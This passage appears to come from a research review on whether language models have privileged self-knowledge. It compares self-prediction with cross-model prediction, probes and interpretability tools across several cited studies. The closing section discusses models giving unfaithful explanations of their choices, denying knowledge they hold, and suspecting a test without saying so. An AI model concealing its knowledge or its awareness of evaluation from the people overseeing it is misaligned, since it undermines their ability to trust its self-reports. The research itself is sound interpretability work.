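where the last term equals 1 when a model describes itself and 0 otherwise. Special access would make $\beta_2$ positive. Similarity did predict the match, but there was no extra benefit from being the same model. After the adjustment for similarity, a model's statements matched its own probabilities slightly less well than they matched those of unrelated models. An experiment on word prediction gave the same result.

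This is a stricter test than Binder and colleagues', but it doesn't refute their result. Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train the models to describe themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before such training. None of the correlations exceeded .25, so the stated preferences contained little information about any model's probabilities. The adjustment also assumes that the effect of similarity is linear up to a perfect match, where all the self-descriptions lie. Comparisons between models that differed only in their random initialization avoid most of this problem, and they showed no significant self-advantage either.

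*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a self-report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with as little computation. Learning that you have a fever by reading a thermometer doesn't count, because anyone else could read it too. In the paper's experiment, models judged their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. They nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models judged it.

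*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling other models, and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions. But it does not treat this as evidence that they are aware of how they process information. Anyone choosing an interpreter mainly needs to know whether a close copy of the model would have the same advantage.

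### Explaining features and decisions

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several explainer models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to a particular kind of text, such as city names. One measure was how closely a description matched a reference description. Another was how well a description of a whole activation predicted where in a text the model would respond, expressed as a correlation multiplied by 100.

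| Explainer | Match with reference | Prediction from description |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, translation not pretrained | 64 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained translation | 74 | 34 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 59 | 39 |

The target described its own features better than the much larger 70B model did, and the paper also reports a self-advantage on two other tasks, including predicting how removing a hint from the prompt would change an answer. But the earlier version of Llama described the features just as well as the target did. The 70B model also improved greatly when the researchers pretrained the step that translates the target's activations into the 70B model's format, instead of training that step from random values along with the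 rest. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from a shared format, which closely related models also have.

A model's explanations of itself can also track changes in its behavior. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to explain its behavior and varied the share of training explanations that were true of its current behavior. When at least 70 percent were true, the model's explanations matched its current behavior better than its original behavior. When 60 percent or less were true, they matched neither well.

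Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations that models give for ordinary decisions. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predicted its judgment about a patient who differed in one or two characteristics, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

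$$\mathrm{gain} = \frac{\mathrm{accuracy\ with} - \mathrm{accuracy\ without}}{1 - \mathrm{accuracy\ without}}$$

Gain is the share of errors that an explanation eliminates, so raising accuracy from 80 to 85 percent is a gain of 25 percent. Across 18 models, gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. To test for self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent.

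The drop is consistent but small, and the borrowed explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. In each one, a model gave its own reasons for the same answer rather than trying to describe the target, so the experiment was a deliberate case of substitution. An outside model trained on the target's past decisions might have closed the remaining gap.

### Predicting whether a model will be right

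Other studies test whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. When the models had only the question, Llama's predictions were 77.6 percent accurate and Qwen's 78.2 percent. When they also had the answer, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

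The comparison without answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama gets about 78 percent of MMLU questions right and a predictor that always expected success would be about as accurate. However, Xiao and colleagues found similar patterns in other settings. They also trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the records of eight models. With the same total amount of data, it was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than eight predictors each trained on a single target. A record of past successes and failures seems to help prediction more than being the model in question.

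Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They gave the same questions to a target model and to other models, and saved each model's activations at the end of the question, before any answer. They then used the target's record of right and wrong answers to train two kinds of probe to predict whether the target would answer correctly. The self-probe used the target's activations, and the external probe used another model's.

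The targets were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and each also served as an outsider for the other two. Three datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) tested factual knowledge, and two (MATH and GSM1K) tested mathematics. Scores are AUCs, where 50 percent is chance.

Across all questions, self-probes had no reliable advantage. Gemma's self-probes beat the external ones on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models, so they may just represent the difficulty of a question better.

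Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones. An external probe that detects signs that Llama will succeed can therefore predict, usually correctly, that Gemma will too. This is the probe's version of own-belief substitution, and on the full set of questions its results look almost the same as if the probe were using information specific to Gemma.

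Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes on disagreement items, where exactly one of the two models was right. They still trained the probes on all questions, because training on disagreement items alone would have let an external probe learn to predict the opposite of the outsider's result. In the original comparison of three models, self-probes did significantly better than external probes for every target on every factual dataset. The next table shows the self-probe's lead over the best external probe in a harder comparison that adds the larger Qwen3 32B. Leads are in percentage points of AUC, averaged over layers.

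| Target | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +1.8 | +3.4 | +2.1 | +2.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | +1.8 | −1.2 | +2.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.0 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −1.0 | +2.2 | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.9 |

All eight leads on factual disagreements in the table are statistically significant. On Mintaka, only Llama's lead was significant. There was no self-advantage in mathematics. On GSM1K, the external probes led by 9 to 15 points for the three smaller targets when each probe used its best layer, though the disagreement sets for those models contained only 142 to 216 questions.

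The results may differ between the subjects because a model's ability to recall the director of an obscure film depends on what that model has learned, whereas the difficulty of an equation depends mostly on the equation, which is available to every model. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the self-probe's lead was near zero in the early layers and became reliably positive a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, roughly where other research suggests models retrieve facts. In mathematics, the self-probe had no consistent lead at any depth.

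Still, the amount of self-knowledge is small. Ashuach and colleagues also report what share $g$ of the distance between the best external score and a perfect score each lead $\Delta$ covers, so the scores themselves follow:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{external}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{g}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{self}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{g} + \Delta$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA disagreements, $\Delta = .034$ and $g = .068$, which gives about 50 percent for the external probe and 53 percent for the self-probe. For Llama, the figures are about 49 and 50 percent. Gemma's self-probe scored about 75 percent over all TriviaQA questions. Most of what the probes could predict was therefore difficulty that the models shared. On disagreement items, the self-probes were only slightly better than chance, though they did somewhat better at their best layers, at about 56 percent for Gemma and 53 percent for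 Llama.

Disagreement items also put external probes at a disadvantage because the outsider fails exactly when the target succeeds. Any sign of the outsider's own success therefore misleads the probe about the target, and a self-probe could score higher for this reason alone. Ashuach and colleagues reject the idea that harder questions explain the gap, because external probes lost more accuracy than self-probes did, but misleading signals from the outsider would also produce that larger loss.

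The self-probe's lead is still evidence that activations contain information specific to one model, since two probes that detected only the difficulty shared by both models should do about equally well. But it doesn't show how much of this information improves the self-probe's predictions and how much worsens the external probe's. Ashuach and colleagues partly address this with another comparison, using an embedding model. This kind of model turns text into numbers but doesn't answer questions, so a probe trained on it can't predict that model's successes instead of the target's. Across all questions, self-probes did slightly better than the embedding probes on facts and no better in mathematics. A more direct test would train one probe on the outsider's activations and another on both models' activations, then check whether adding the target's activations improves predictions across all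 questions.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated system that searches a target model's responses for unexpected behavior, edits the prompt, and measures whether the behavior changes. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's explanation. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

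Each experiment produces a claim that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. A good explanation of the behavior should help an observer tell true claims from false ones.

The researchers used 1,294 such claims about Gemma to test three interpretability tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into labeled features. A predictor model read the conversation and judged each claim, either without a tool or using one tool up to five times. The table gives AUCs in percent.

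| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 78.4 | 65.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.2 |

None of the tools improved on the no-access baseline, and two made Gemini worse. The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, mostly to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell on true claims and rose on false ones. The autoencoder's explanations often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of true claims.

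One failure resembles substitution. Gemma had requested data about the Twitch channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's explanations described examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The interpreter may have added its own knowledge of the name, although Gemma's activations could have contained the same association.

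The tools can still be useful despite these results. They have helped researchers find secrets that fine-tuning put into a model, where the revealing concept appears nowhere in the prompt. In these experiments, the cause was always in the prompt, where the predictor could see it. But the results do raise the standard for claiming that a tool has succeeded. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reviewed the four case studies in the original paper on natural language autoencoders, including the replies in Russian and the planned rhyme, and found that Opus could guess the cause of each from a description of the behavior alone.

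Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also used the claims to compare self-prediction with cross-prediction. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each on 23,944 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted itself better than the other did. Li, Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found a self-advantage for the same two models on the narrower question about hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that the self-advantage may be fragile, or that models must first learn a target's general habits before self-access can help. If the second explanation is right, a self-advantage should appear with more training data, but they did not test this.

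Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also found mixed results. They trained models to predict how often an edit would change an answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama predicted its own, but comparing Qwen with GPT-OSS 20B showed an advantage for self-prediction. They conclude that the explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself.

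In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received measurements of their own past behavior and predicted how they would behave on new tests. Their predictions correlated at .19 with their actual behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of the same records, and its predictions of those models' behavior correlated at .28. Models also gained no more from reading their own history than from reading another model's.

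### How similarity helps and hides

Self-simulation and own-belief substitution can be the same process, in which a model works out its own answer and reports it as the target's. The answer is right when the model is describing itself, and when it is describing another model, the answer is right more often the more alike the two are. This may be why Song, Mahowald and Hu found that a model's statements matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, although all the matches were weak.

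An interpreter copied from the target before the target's latest training can report its own answers as the target's. These reports will be correct where the training changed nothing, but elsewhere they will describe the old model. Binder and colleagues' GPT-4o avoided this error because the model making the prediction had changed too.

A better solution than using an unrelated interpreter is to keep the closely related one and vary what the target knows, as Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues did when they gave three copies of a model different secret words. An unrelated interpreter does not solve the problem because it shares most of its beliefs with the target, since both models learned from similar text. It is also worse at reading the target's activations, as Qwen's results on Llama's features suggest, so its mistakes may come from poor translation instead of substitution.

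Similarity between models also affects how to interpret the studies that found a self-advantage. When Llama predicts its own behavior better than GPT-4o does, the reason may be that GPT-4o lacks access to Llama's internal states, or just that it is a different kind of model. A near copy of Llama, trained on the same examples, would be a better comparison. If the copy predicted Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, the advantage would extend to the whole family of models, and interpreters built from copies could share it.

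### When a self-report can be the standard

A model's direct answer to a question differs from its description of itself. If a target is asked for the capital of Australia, its answer is an instance of the behavior being studied, but its report of whether a hint influenced that answer is a prediction about itself and may be wrong.

Capable models make such mistakes on simple cases. Zeng and colleagues added a misleading statement to a math problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved. GPT-5.5 then gave the wrong answer in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini in all 10, but both said the statement would not change their answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 percent chance that its code for one task would call at least one function from a list of common ones, but only one of five samples did.

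In Mayne and colleagues' tests, between 5 and 15 percent of models' explanations of their own choices led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An interpreter that correctly reported the effect of gender would have contradicted the model's own account.

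The right standard for an interpreter therefore depends on what it claims:

| Interpreter's claim about the target | Standard |
|---|---|
| It believes that Melbourne is the capital of Australia | Its direct answers, over several attempts and question formats |
| It would answer differently without the hint | Its behavior with and without the hint |
| It knows the user's gender but denies it | The knowledge that researchers trained into it |
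| It suspects a test but doesn't mention this | No direct standard |

The target's direct answers are a good standard only when it has no reason to conceal what it knows. Evaluators need to ask questions in several formats because a model can show that it knows a fact in one format and appear not to know it in another, as happened with the PersonaQA targets. A target's statement about its own knowledge, such as "I don't know who that is", is weaker evidence than its attempt to answer.

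Behavior is also an imperfect standard because models don't always give the same answer twice. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always knew a model's most likely answer would reach 78 percent on their measure of gain for Qwen3 32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B, instead of 100. Researchers should therefore compare an interpreter's account with the target's behavior over many samples and not count unavoidable randomness as the interpreter's error.

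The hardest case is when the target suspects a test but doesn't say so, because it may behave exactly as it would without the suspicion. If it denies suspecting a test, the denial could be honest, mistaken or deceptive. Researchers then have to rely on indirect methods that don't require the target to describe itself accurately, such as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' comparison with more realistic prompts.
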